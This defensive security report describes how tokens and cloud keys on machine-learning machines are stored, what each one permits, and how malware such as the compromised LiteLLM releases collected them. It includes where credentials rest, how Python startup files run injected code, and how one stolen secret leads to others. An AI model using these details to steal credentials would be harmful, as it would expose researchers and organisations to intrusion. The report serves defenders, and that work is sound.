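# Theft of machine-learning platform tokens and cloud keys as the first stage of an intrusion

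## The secrets on a machine used for machine learning

Machine-learning work relies on remote services. A researcher's computer fetches models from one company, sends measurements to another, reads training data from a cloud store and sends heavy computation to a cluster, a group of machines that run jobs together. To identify itself to each service, a program sends a secret (or credential), which is any token, key or password the service accepts as proof of identity. A program may have to do this hundreds of times a day with nobody at the keyboard, so a copy of the secret usually stays on the machine.

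Anyone who copies those secrets can log in from another computer without breaking into the services. Criminals do this on a large scale. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes a group that inserted malicious code into widely used developer tools and stole cloud access tokens, cluster secrets and SSH keys (files that let a user log in to a remote machine). The FBI expects affiliated groups to use the stolen secrets long after the theft.

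### One day's work

Most Python users install libraries, which are bundles of code written by other people, from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Installing a public library from PyPI requires no secret, but some of the library's code can run straight away. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) analyses 370 Python packages and sorts the malicious code in them by behaviour. Its tally has 155 entries for code that runs during installation and 25 for code that runs at import, when a program loads the library. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) explains that importing one module can also load its parent package and trigger further imports, so code may run from libraries that the researcher never chose by name.

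The researcher next downloads a model from Hugging Face, a model hub where people store and share models and datasets. Many models there are open to anyone, but a private model, or a "gated" one whose owner decides who may have it, requires an access token. A course guide from the University of Virginia lists Meta's Llama models among those that require a token. The researcher logs in once. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the login tool saves a token, and later downloads use it by default.

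A training script reports its progress to an experiment tracker, a service that records training runs, settings and saved files. Weights & Biases, a popular tracker, identifies users by an API key, a long string that a program presents in place of a username and password.

The training data are stored in a bucket, a named store of files in a cloud service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns a protected file only if the request's credentials allow it. Those credentials are either an access key or temporary credentials that AWS issues for the session.

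Last, the researcher submits the job to the cluster, in many laboratories from a "login node" that they connect to with an SSH key. Other clusters run Kubernetes, software that distributes programs in isolated units called containers. A program inside a container can use a service account token to give Kubernetes instructions. MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token*, an entry in the US non-profit's public catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that an intruder who takes over the container may also get the token.

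### Where the secrets rest

Most login tools save what they receive in the user's home folder, under names that their makers publish.

| Secret | Usual resting place |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face token | Two files in a hidden cache folder |
| Weights & Biases key | The .netrc file, a settings file or an environment variable |
| AWS access key | A credentials file in the .aws folder |
| AWS temporary credentials and sign-in tokens | Cache folders inside .aws |
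| Kubernetes service account token | Inside the container that runs the job |

The AWS files are plain text, according to AWS's documentation. According to Weights & Biases' *wandb login*, the tracker looks for a key first in an environment variable, then in a settings file, then in .netrc, and prompts the user only if it finds none. Users who follow the guide at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, log in to the tracker on the cluster's login node, and the tool appends the key to their .netrc file there. Following *Weights & Biases*, a handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, also puts the key in .netrc.

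An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. It suits machines that nobody logs in to. Weights & Biases requires users to supply the key this way if nobody has run the login command on the remote machine. MosaicML's *Weights & Biases* explains how to make a training platform put the key in each run's environment.

Secrets also end up in places not designed to hold them, such as notebooks, which are documents that mix code with text and results. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* includes a sample that puts the token directly into Python code, and Weights & Biases offers setting the key inside the script as an alternative on shared machines. A key typed into a notebook is saved with the file and goes wherever the file goes. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) points out that notebook servers were designed for a single user on a local machine, but many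 organisations now run them on company networks, in the cloud or on shared platforms. The shell, the program that accepts typed commands, keeps a history of them, so Hugging Face advises against pasting a token into a command. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found thousands of keys in the configuration files that connect AI coding assistants to outside tools, and that popular setup guides often recommend putting them there.

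None of these places normally keeps out a program that the user runs. Operating systems grant access to files mainly by user account, and a program gets the permissions of the account that starts it, so the official login tool and a newly installed library can both open the credentials file. A library can also read environment variables, because a program passes them to the programs it starts. *DySec* (2025) describes a PyPI package, phpass, that sent environment variables such as AWS access keys to an attacker's server. Developers can restrict libraries. *Threadbox* (2025), for example, describes a research system that lets them grant each part of a program only the permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the network. An ordinary installation has no such limits unless someone sets them.

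Research machines tend to hold many secrets and run a lot of unfamiliar code. Each service in a project has its own login, and researchers constantly install new libraries, often in the newest version. After attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, PyPI's *Incident Report* estimated that 40–50% of its installations were not fixed to a particular version. On a shared account, one program can reach several people's keys. A forum user, zqbi, complained in *Wandb disable local api key storage* that on a server where everyone worked under one account, the experiment tracker Weights & Biases saved each new key to a common file, overwriting a key that a colleague might be using. Long jobs run overnight, when nobody is there to type a password, so the key has to be stored on the machine, and often on several. Ray's *Using Weights & Biases with Tune*, a guide to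 spreading training over many computers, has users log in to the tracker on every one of them. GitGuardian examined the data taken by Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading program that stole secrets from software developers in late 2025, and found more than ten secrets on 44% of the affected machines. Most of those machines were automated build servers, so the figure may not apply to research machines.

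### What the holder of a copy can do

Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. The service makes no further check of the holder's identity. Hugging Face tokens work like this. An AWS access key is not strictly a bearer token, because the program signs each request with the secret half of the key, which it never sends. The distinction hardly matters to a thief, because both halves are stored in the same file.

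How long a copy stays useful depends on the kind of secret. Long-lived keys, such as AWS access keys and PyPI API tokens, work until someone revokes them. Short-lived credentials expire by themselves, and AWS customers can set theirs to last from a few minutes to several hours. Expiry protects less if the machine also holds the means of renewal. Hugging Face's default browser login, for instance, produces a token that expires but renews itself as long as the user keeps working. MITRE warns that attackers sometimes steal refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

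The scope of a secret is the set of actions and resources it permits. A Hugging Face token can allow reading only, reading and writing, or access to a few named models. The service should refuse any request outside that scope, even if the token is valid.

Revoking a secret makes it stop working, and rotating it means revoking it and issuing a new one. Both happen at the service. Logging out of Hugging Face on a laptop deletes the tokens stored there but doesn't disable copies on other computers. To disable those, the owner has to delete or refresh the token in the account settings. Hugging Face also lets anyone who finds a leaked token revoke it. Some tokens are harder to revoke because they contain their own proof of what they permit, and the service accepts them without checking a central record. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal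 systems* explains that these tokens remain valid until they expire unless the operator adds other controls.

### Why a second login factor does not help

Many services ask for a second factor at login, such as a code from a phone. This works well against stolen passwords. Diallo, Peel and Winterford, in *Defending against Session Hijacking*, cite research that Google commissioned in 2019, in which second factors stopped 99% of automated attacks on credentials and 93% of phishing campaigns. But after login, the service issues a token so that the user need not repeat the check, and from then on the token alone is enough for access.

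One of AWS's own tools asks for the user's one-time code and then writes temporary credentials to the machine. Anyone who copies those credentials can use them until they expire without entering a code. *Session Management*, from the US standards institute NIST, cautions that access and refresh tokens could stay valid long after the login session has ended. Changing the password may not help either, according to MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*. MITRE also lists the theft of browser cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website, as a way past some second factors.

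Some tokens are tied to a cryptographic key that stays in protected storage on the device. The service requires proof that the key is present, so a copied token fails without it. NIST describes such schemes as a way to reduce the risk of theft, but an ordinary API key in a text file lacks this protection.

### From running code to a working login

A theft of this sort goes through five stages:

1. The attacker's code runs on the machine.
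2. The code collects secrets from files, environment variables and sometimes memory.
3. It sends them to a place that the attacker can reach.
4. The attacker validates them, that is, checks which ones still work.
5. The attacker uses the working ones.

The 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with an earlier theft. According to PyPI, a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, exposed an API token, and releases of LiteLLM containing malware then appeared on PyPI. The malware ran on installation and sent credentials and files to a remote server. PyPI quarantined the releases about two and a half hours after their upload. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times, though the number of infected machines may be lower because one system may download the same package repeatedly. If such malware finds a developer's token for PyPI or for GitHub, the main host of open-source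 code, the attackers can plant malware in that developer's packages too. Using access to one system to gain access to another is called a pivot.

Validation matters because much of what a thief collects is useless. Shai-Hulud 2 took 33,185 distinct secrets, and SC Media reports that 3,760 of them, about 11%, were valid when GitGuardian analysed them. The share may well have been higher on the day of the theft, before owners had time to react. Checking a token takes no special skill, since a service accepts a working one and rejects an expired or revoked one. Hugging Face's revocation service gives the same reply whether or not a submitted token exists, so that nobody can use it to find out which tokens work.

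### Malicious packages, infostealers and accidents

A malicious package is a software library, fake or hijacked, that runs an attacker's code when someone installs or uses it. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new projects, often with names that resemble those of popular libraries. The LiteLLM attackers put their code into a package that people already trusted, so checking the spelling of its name would not have protected users.

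An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from a machine and sends them to an attacker. An infostealer can arrive in a malicious package, so the two terms overlap, but security companies mostly use "infostealer" for programs that take data from a person's browser. Huntress' *From Cookies to Keys* describes thieves who take session tokens and cookies for email, cloud services and developer platforms and sell them on criminal markets. The buyer may have had no part in the theft.

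Many secrets leak without any malware because their owners publish them by mistake. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) examines what researchers accidentally reveal in the source files of their preprints. Anyone can see a secret exposed this way, including its owner and the companies that scan for leaks, whereas a theft leaves the original in place on the machine, and the owner may notice nothing until someone uses the copy. Shai-Hulud 2 combined theft with public exposure by putting the secrets it stole into GitHub repositories that it created with its victims' own tokens.

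The remedy in both cases is to revoke or rotate the secret, but people often do something else. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* followed more than 22,000 working secrets that developers had exposed on two code-hosting services, GitLab and Bitbucket. The vast majority of developers who tried to repair the damage overwrote the file, deleted the project or rewrote its history, all of which leave the secret working. GitHub's security staff revoke or rotate the secret first whenever they can, then decide what to do about the old copies.

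## What each kind of key opens by design

Platforms publish the permissions and lifetimes of the credentials they issue because customers need this information to set up access. Anyone can therefore look up how much a thief could do with a given key. Permissions and lifetimes often differ more within one platform than between platforms. GitHub, for example, issues some credentials that last for a single job and others that never expire.

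### Hugging Face tokens

Hugging Face stores each model or dataset, along with its earlier versions, in a repository. A user who creates a token in the account settings picks one of three roles for it. A read token lets its holder download from every repository the user can read, including the user's own private repositories and those of any organisation the user belongs to. A write token also lets its holder change every repository the user can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources the user selects, such as one model in one organisation.

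No token grants more access than its user has. Hugging Face combines the token's role with the user's role in each organisation, so a write token cannot be used to change an organisation's models if its user may only read them. Tokens belonging to senior staff are more dangerous because they can carry more access. If someone who administers three organisations keeps one write token in a text file, anyone who steals that file gets write access to all three.

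Hugging Face explains how to delete or refresh a token made in the settings but mentions no expiry date, so owners should assume the token works until someone revokes it.

Under the default policy in Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, an organisation accepts tokens of every role. Only organisations on the paid Team and Enterprise plans can restrict access to fine-grained tokens, and they can also require an administrator to approve each one. An organisation needs an Enterprise plan to revoke a member's token, and the revoked token still works for everything the member can reach outside that organisation.

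A fine-grained token can still grant broad access. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions ranging from Read-Only to Full Access, and users can attach whole organisations to a token with one click. A policy that allows only fine-grained tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that members choose narrow ones.

Hugging Face has added two ways for automated systems to avoid using a person's token. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), Enterprise organisations have been able to create service accounts, which are identities for programs, since June 2026. These accounts accept only fine-grained tokens. The same month, the company began letting release pipelines (automated systems that build a project and publish new versions) publish models without storing a Hugging Face token. The pipeline proves its identity at the start of each run and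 receives a short-lived token, which lets it either publish to particular repositories or read the gated models that a particular user may read.

### Experiment-tracker keys

Weights & Biases (W&B) offers fewer choices. W&B's *Manage API keys* describes a personal key that works in every organisation the user belongs to. A researcher who works at a company and collaborates with a university may have one key for both, so the theft of that key from a university machine would expose the company's projects. Service account keys have narrower access. A team service account's key works only in that team, while an organisation service account's key works across all the organisation's teams.

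Enterprise customers of the shared cloud service can require keys that belong to their own organisation. A member's general-purpose key then stops working there, so a thief who stole it elsewhere can't use it to get in.

What the thief finds depends on what the training scripts upload. A project can contain measurements, settings, console logs and source code, and often checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during training. A late checkpoint may be as good as the finished model. W&B also stores traces from applications built on language models, which can include users' questions and the answers. A service-account key lets its holder read from or write to the projects in its scope, so a thief could use it to copy a checkpoint or tamper with an experiment's record. Logs and settings may also contain other secrets if a script printed its configuration at startup.

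An exposed W&B key stays valid until someone deletes it. Users must rotate keys manually by creating a new key, updating every job that uses the old one, and then deleting the old one. Both keys work in the meantime. If a key has become public, W&B advises customers to delete it immediately, without waiting to update the jobs. This cuts off every job still using the key, so a laboratory with week-long training runs might well hesitate.

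W&B also tells users not to keep keys in plain text configuration files and recommends a secrets manager, a service that stores secrets centrally and provides them to authorized programs. However, W&B's own login tool saves the key in a plain text configuration file.

Other machine-learning services offer more control over individual keys. Modular's *API keys* describes a model-serving platform where users can choose a key's scopes and expiry date. But any member of an organisation can view and copy its keys at any time, so a thief who gets into one member's account could collect them all.

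### Static and temporary cloud keys

An AWS access key lets its holder do whatever AWS allows the user behind it to do. Administrators set those permissions by writing policies, which are rules about who may take which actions on which resources and under what conditions. The key looks the same whatever the policies allow. A thief could use it only to download the training data in a single bucket if the policy is narrow, but a broader policy could also let them overwrite or delete the data, start expensive machines and change other people's permissions.

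The worst key to lose is one for the root user, the identity that created the account. It has full access, and AWS notes that administrators can't restrict it with ordinary policies. The only way to limit it is with a special policy that an organisation with several AWS accounts can set above the account level. AWS tells customers not to use the root user for everyday work.

Instead of using a long-lived access key, a person or program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials from AWS. AWS recommends temporary credentials wherever possible. Their expiry limits how long a thief can use them, but until then they carry all of the role's permissions. A stolen temporary credential for an administrator's role gives full control for an hour or several hours, long enough to copy a model, delete a bucket or create a new permanent key.

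A thief who also takes the saved sign-in token from the laptop might be able to renew the credentials for as long as the user still has the permission. Google Cloud restricts programs from using a service account's token to create another token for the same account, so that thieves can't keep renewing a stolen one indefinitely.

Each AWS credential also belongs to one account. A company that keeps its research and customer-facing products in separate accounts gets some protection, because a research key doesn't work in the product account unless an administrator has linked the two.

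### GitHub tokens

GitHub has the widest range of lifetimes. Its reference list for security incidents, which GitHub wrote to help customers revoke credentials quickly, includes these:

| Credential | Lifetime | Belongs to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic personal access token | Until revoked | A user |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to a year, or no expiry | A user |
| Token for an outside app (OAuth app) | Until revoked | A user |
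| User token for a GitHub App | 8 hours | A user |
| Refresh token for a GitHub App | 6 months | A user |
| Installation token for a GitHub App | 1 hour | An installed app |
| Built-in token for automated jobs | Length of the job | One run of the job |
| SSH key | Until removed | A user |
| Deploy key | Until removed | One repository |

Classic personal access tokens are the broadest tokens that developers commonly make for themselves. The user chooses which kinds of action, or scopes, to allow, such as working with repositories, but can't limit the token to particular repositories. A token with repository access covers all repositories in the user's own account and in every organisation where the user has access. If the user selects no scopes, the token gives access only to public information.

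With a fine-grained token, the user selects one owner (a person or an organisation), then particular repositories, then read or write access for each type of data. Organisation owners can require approval before such a token works on their private resources. GitHub recommends these tokens, but according to its *Managing your personal access tokens*, they don't yet work for contributing to a public project where the user isn't a member, or for working across several organisations at once. Many researchers do both, which gives them a reason to keep a classic token.

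GitHub removes personal access tokens that go unused for a year and revokes any published in a public repository. Neither rule protects much against a quiet theft, since the thief has no reason to publish the token and using it prevents its removal for inactivity.

Token lifetimes are getting shorter. GitHub's command-line tool began offering optional eight-hour tokens in October 2026, and GitHub plans to make them the default. In *GitHub CLI's New Expiring Tokens Still Leave Your Refresh Token Exposed*, Suzuki (2026) welcomes the change but argues that malware can still take the refresh token. From 5 January 2027, newly registered apps can issue only eight-hour user tokens (oaoage, *GitHub*, 2026). Tokens issued before that date keep their old lifetime, so the long-lived ones already on laptops will remain valid. The tokens that installed apps use have a one-hour limit, which GitHub kept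 when it changed their format (GitHub, 2026).

A thief with write access to a repository's contents can change the code that other people run. GitHub has a separate permission for the files that define a release pipeline. That permission deserves particular care because anyone who can edit those files can influence how the pipeline uses its secrets, including secrets that the thief could not view with the stolen token.

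### SSH keys

An SSH key has a private half, which stays in a file on the user's machine, and a public half, which the user registers with the remote machine or service. An ordinary key has no expiry date and works until the remote side removes the public half from its list. On a university cluster, that may not happen until somebody closes the account.

On a login node, the key usually opens a session with all the user's permissions. A thief can submit jobs and can read, change or delete the user's files, as well as files in any shared folder where the user has the same rights. The thief can also read any secrets that other tools have saved in the user's home folder on the cluster. At institutions whose guides instruct researchers to log in to W&B on the cluster, those secrets include the tracker key, even if it was never stored on the laptop.

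If a passphrase protects the private file, a thief needs both. GitHub explains that Git, the version-control program, asks for the passphrase at every use unless the user has stored the key. Most people store it for convenience, but a program running on the machine may then be able to use the key without the passphrase.

On GitHub, a user's SSH key covers the repositories that the user can access, while a deploy key covers one repository. If an organisation's owner revokes a member's fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with that token continue to work. A thief with a token that permits it could therefore create an SSH key, which the organisation would have to find and remove separately. GitHub does delete deploy keys along with the personal access token that created them.

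### Kubernetes credentials

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers. By default, every pod receives a service account token, even if its program never needs to give the cluster instructions. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, these tokens last one hour by default. The cluster renews them while the pod runs, and they stop working when the pod is deleted.

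Deleting the pod is also the only way to cancel such a token early, which for a training job means stopping the job. Even then, a service outside the cluster may accept the token until it expires if the service verifies it without querying the cluster.

Administrators can still create Kubernetes service account tokens that never expire. Versions before 1.22 created them automatically, and clusters that have been running for years may still have some. From version 1.29, clusters invalidate the automatically created tokens after a year without use, but not those an administrator made by hand.

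Roles grant permissions by listing the allowed actions, either for the whole cluster or for one namespace, a named division of the cluster. Some permissions are much broader than they look. Kubernetes' guide *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* points out that anyone with permission to list secrets can read their contents as well as their names. Every researcher who submits jobs needs permission to start programs in a namespace, and this also gives indirect access to the secrets and storage in that namespace and to the rights of every service account there. The guide therefore advises operators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to put users who don't trust each other in separate namespaces.

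Suppose twenty people submit training jobs in one namespace of a research cluster, and each has stored a Hugging Face token and a tracker key for those jobs. A thief with one person's credential could obtain all twenty people's tokens and keys. Other permissions let the holder issue new tokens for existing service accounts. Kubernetes skips permission checks for one built-in administrators' group, so its members can do anything in the cluster, even if their roles are removed.

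### Copying a private model and altering a published one

A thief can copy a private model with read access, but altering a published model requires write access to the place where other people download it. Read access doesn't help with tampering because anyone can already read a public model.

| Where the model is | Permission to copy a private model | Permission to alter a published one |
| --- | --- | --- |
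| Hugging Face | Read access to the repository | Write access to the repository |
| W&B project | Read access to the project | Write access to the project |
| Cloud bucket | Reading files in the bucket | Writing files in the bucket |
| GitHub repository | Reading contents | Writing contents |

Hugging Face also separates read and write access where it stores files. According to its *Authentication and Authorization*, a program must obtain a separate storage token for each repository and branch (a parallel version of the repository's files). The program can get an upload token only if its main token has write access there. Someone without write access can still propose a change (a pull request), but the model's owners decide whether to accept it.

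Write access usually includes read access, as it does with Hugging Face's write tokens and GitHub's permissions, so a thief with a write token can read data as well as change it. A cloud policy can grant write access alone, for instance by letting a training job save checkpoints to a bucket without being able to read what is already there.

Hugging Face's upload tool sends files to the main branch by default, and its download tool fetches the latest version from that branch. If a thief uploads an altered model, the next person to download it with the default settings would therefore receive the altered version. Users can avoid this by requesting a specific commit, which is one exact version of the files. The upload tool can also delete files from a repository while adding new ones, so permission to upload is enough for sabotage.

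An owner can recover more fully from tampering with a model than from its theft. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions, so the owner of an altered model can restore the right files, although people who downloaded it in the meantime still have the bad copy. If a model is stolen, the owner can revoke the token to prevent another download but can't take back the copy the thief already has. Even a read-only token is therefore a serious risk for a company whose main asset is an unreleased model.

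If a release pipeline on GitHub can publish a model to Hugging Face by proving its identity, no token for that job is stored on a laptop for malware to steal. But a thief who can change the pipeline's instructions may still be able to publish an altered model, so the owner has to guard write access on GitHub as carefully as write access on Hugging Face.

### How one secret leads to others

Secrets often give access to places that contain more secrets. To find out how much a theft from one machine exposes, a defender can start with the secrets on that machine, add every secret that is readable in the systems they open, and repeat until nothing new appears. In symbols:

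K(n+1) = K(n) ∪ H(A(K(n)))

K(0) is the set of secrets on the machine, and K(n) is the set after n rounds. A gives the systems those secrets open and the permissions they grant there. H gives the secrets that someone with those permissions could read. The sign ∪ combines two sets, counting shared items once. Because the set never shrinks and an organisation has a limited number of secrets, the process always ends.

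The following example is hypothetical. A laptop holds four secrets:

- a Hugging Face token that can read one model
- a W&B key for one team
- a deploy key for one GitHub repository
- an AWS access key

The first three lead to no further secrets. The AWS key can read a secrets store that contains six more, for a total of 10. One of those six administers a cluster whose jobs hold another five, bringing the total to 15. The newly opened systems lead to no more secrets.

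Small changes in permissions make a large difference to the result:

| Setting | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| AWS key can't read the store | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AWS key can read two of the six, neither for the cluster | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Cluster secret can see the status of jobs but not their secrets | 4 | 10 | 10 |

In all four rows, malware would steal the same four secrets from the laptop, but removing one permission from the AWS key protects eleven other secrets. A secrets store like the one W&B recommends therefore helps only if the machine's own cloud key can't read all of it. Otherwise, the owner has moved the keys from several text files to one place where a thief can read them all with a single login.

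Even if the AWS key in the example were a temporary credential with an hour left, a thief who read the store within that hour would still have its six secrets after the key expired. Any long-lived secrets among them would continue to work.

A defender applying the rule to a real organisation must decide what to count. Some permissions let the holder create new secrets instead of reading existing ones, as with Kubernetes service account tokens, and H should include those. A release pipeline may let someone use a secret without seeing it, which the rule misses unless the defender adds the systems that the pipeline can change. The rule overcounts if a system accepts logins only from the company's network, or if a secret expires before the thief gets to it. The total also gives every secret the same weight, although one token with write access to a popular model could do more harm than the other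 fourteen secrets together.

### Limits of the documentation

Documentation shows what a secret permits under given settings, but not which settings people choose. For example, Hugging Face's default policy accepts broad tokens, but nobody can tell from this how many organisations have kept the default, or how many members have made a write token when a read token would have been enough. Only surveys of real tokens, such as leaked ones, can measure this.

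Platforms describe how their controls should work, but a software error could let a token do more than its listed scope allows, and an administrator could misunderstand a policy and grant more access than intended. The rules also change, as they will in January 2027 with GitHub's new limits for apps.

A list of permissions doesn't show what thieves do with them. A thief who could reach 15 secrets from a laptop may stop after the first four, and may want the AWS key only to run machines at the owner's expense.

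## What the malware's code shows it collects

Analysts take malware's code apart to list what it looks for on a machine. The list can show whether the attackers specifically wanted machine-learning secrets. Some malware looks for them directly, for example in the database where an AI service stores its keys. Other malware copies broad categories, such as all environment variables, and picks up a researcher's experiment-tracker key along with everything else. The attackers get the key either way, but those who wrote code to find one kind of key have probably thought about how to use it.

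### An early case: torchtriton

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, depends on a package that its developers once distributed from their own server as torchtriton. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Python's standard installer, pip, gave priority to the copy on PyPI, so it installed the malicious package for people who used it to get PyTorch's daily test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The PyTorch team reported that the malicious code ran when a program imported the library.

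The code collected environment variables, SSH keys, Git settings, basic facts about the machine and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder. None of this is specific to machine learning, but the people who installed the malware were trying out test versions of a machine-learning library, and some of them probably kept an experiment-tracker key or a cloud key in an environment variable. The code would have collected such a key with the other variables, even if the attackers didn't know what it was for.

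### LiteLLM in March 2026

The first two malicious releases of LiteLLM, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on 24 March 2026. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) found the same malware in both. It looked for:

- environment variables and the history of typed commands
- SSH keys
- credentials for cloud services and databases
- data from Kubernetes and Docker, a common tool for running containers
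- secrets that release pipelines use
- wallet files, which can hold the keys to cryptocurrency

The list would suit an attack on almost any software company. It doesn't include model hubs, experiment trackers or language model providers, although many LiteLLM users keep keys for those providers in environment variables. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* calls AI services that hold many keys "high-value collateral" in the campaign. The same group had already hijacked security scanners, and three days after LiteLLM it hijacked Telnyx, a library for telephone services. The Telnyx malware was a different program but also collected credentials and sensitive files. The group seems to have taken whatever developers had, which for LiteLLM's users happened to include AI keys.

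Some of the group's malware read memory as well as files. In the Trivy attack, which came before the LiteLLM attack, it read the memory of the program that runs GitHub's automated jobs. A job has to hold its secrets in memory while it uses them, so keeping them out of files would not have protected them.

The LiteLLM malware could also use one kind of secret on its own, a Kubernetes service account token. If it found a working one, it could try to start new pods with high privileges and spread through the cluster. A training job that installed the bad release would normally have had such a token, though not necessarily one with permission to start those pods.

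Datadog advises victims to count both the secrets on the machine and those the affected program could have requested from elsewhere, such as AWS's central secrets store. It suggests searching AWS's logs for unusual requests to read that store.

### Malware that starts with Python

The two March releases differed in what triggered the malware. In 1.82.7, the attackers put the malware in the part of LiteLLM that runs a proxy, a server that passes requests to language models, so it ran only when a program loaded that part. In 1.82.8, they added a file that Python reads whenever it starts.

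Python keeps installed libraries in a common folder. At startup, it checks the folder for certain small files and runs any instructions in them before it starts the user's program. These files have ordinary uses, such as listing other folders where Python can find libraries. But any package can add one during installation. After that, the same copy of Python runs the package's instructions before every program, even one that never loads the package.

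Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that running pip triggers the malware, as does the helper program that many code editors run in the background to check Python code. A researcher could therefore trigger it by opening an editor. Snyk adds that pip's integrity check did not catch the malware, because the check compares the installed files with a list inside the package, and the attackers had published the package with genuine credentials and a correct list.

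Malware that runs whenever Python starts can also read more secrets. Suppose a researcher installs LiteLLM for a small experiment and later starts a training run that doesn't use it. The training platform puts a Weights & Biases key in that run's environment, but the key is never in a file. Malware that runs only when LiteLLM is loaded would miss the key, but malware that starts with Python runs inside the training program and can read it.

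Many researchers keep a separate Python environment for each project, which gives only limited protection against the malware. Each environment has its own folder of libraries, and a startup file in one doesn't run in the others. But the malware can still read the credentials in the home folder, which usually work for all the user's projects.

For 1.82.7, Datadog suggests that investigators look first at systems that loaded the proxy. For 1.82.8, almost any use of Python in the affected environment would have been enough to run the malware. Datadog warns against treating a system as safe unless its owner can prove that the malware never ran.

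### LiteLLM in October 2026

Attackers got malware into LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, in version 1.107.0. By the times given in KIberblick's German news report, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the release was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Infected container images, the ready-made files from which containers start, remained available for almost an hour longer. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package.

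The malware ran every time Python started, as the malware in version 1.82.8 did. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it was in all seven versions of the package, for Linux, macOS and Windows. It was not in the project's public source code, so people who read the code on GitHub before installing would not have found it.

Its targets overlapped with those of March: SSH keys, cloud credentials and release-pipeline secrets. Singh's list also has three categories that Datadog's list for March lacks:

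- tokens for AI tools
- passwords saved in browsers
- the keys for language-model providers that a LiteLLM proxy stores in its database

The third item is the clearest sign in any of these packages that the attackers wanted AI secrets, because someone had to know that LiteLLM has such a database and write code to read it. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* and Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) also report the theft of provider keys. The phrase "AI tools" is looser and could cover the login for a coding assistant as well as a token for a model hub.

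KIberblick mentions one more target, the temporary credentials used by machines rented from a cloud company. Such a machine can request credentials for its assigned role from an internal service, so the owner need not store a long-lived key on it. The October malware made the same request, as any program on the machine usually can.

The package also contained a backdoor. Singh found that it reran the collector every hour and downloaded and ran new code from a server the attackers controlled. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), also covers the credential theft and the remote loading of code.

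Hourly collection weakens two common precautions, temporary credentials and key rotation. Temporary credentials become useless to a thief when they expire, but the malware can collect their replacements. If an owner issues new keys and saves them on the infected machine before removing the malware, those keys may also be stolen within the hour.

### Why attackers want a gateway's keys

Many organisations run LiteLLM as an AI gateway, a server between their own programs and the companies that provide language models. According to KIberblick, this puts models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others behind one interface, with shared budgets and logs. The gateway needs a key for each provider to pass requests on. It also issues its own keys, called virtual keys, to the people and programs that use it, and has a master key for administration.

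In a hypothetical laboratory, fifty researchers use three providers through one gateway. Malware on a researcher's laptop might find one virtual key. The thief could use it only through the gateway and within the laboratory's budget for it, and an administrator could cancel it without affecting the other forty-nine researchers. Malware on the gateway could find all three provider keys. The thief could use those directly with the providers, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs, though the providers may have limits of their own. Revoking the keys would interrupt everyone's work until the laboratory replaced them.

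Microsoft (2026) investigated a theft of this kind and break-ins at two other types of AI service. Microsoft believes the intruders in all three cases got in through the service itself, which its owners had exposed to the internet. No malicious package was involved, but the targets were similar.

On the LiteLLM gateway, the malware first read the running service's environment variables and picked out those that looked like credentials, including provider keys, the master key, passwords and the login details for the gateway's database. It then used those login details to open the database and copy its records of models and virtual keys. These records could also contain provider keys.

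The second service was RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions from an organisation's documents. The attackers changed the program to send them each provider key as users entered it in the settings, along with the names of the provider and the model. If a victim noticed strange charges and entered a replacement key on the same page, the attackers would have received that key too.

The third was Kestra, which runs sequences of automated tasks. The intruders used its access to Docker to read the environment variables of other containers on the same machine. These variables can hold cloud keys and database passwords for services unrelated to Kestra. The intruders also used the machine to mine cryptocurrency, as they did on the LiteLLM gateway.

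Microsoft had records of the malware running on the LiteLLM gateway, which are better evidence than the code alone. The records show the malware reading credentials and sending them out. Because they come from one gateway, they can't show how common such thefts are.

### Stealers in model repositories

A model repository can hold programs as well as model weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a program that infected Windows computers with an infostealer when people ran it. The repository showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but HiddenLayer also noticed signs of artificial activity, so the number is a poor guide to how many people ran the program.

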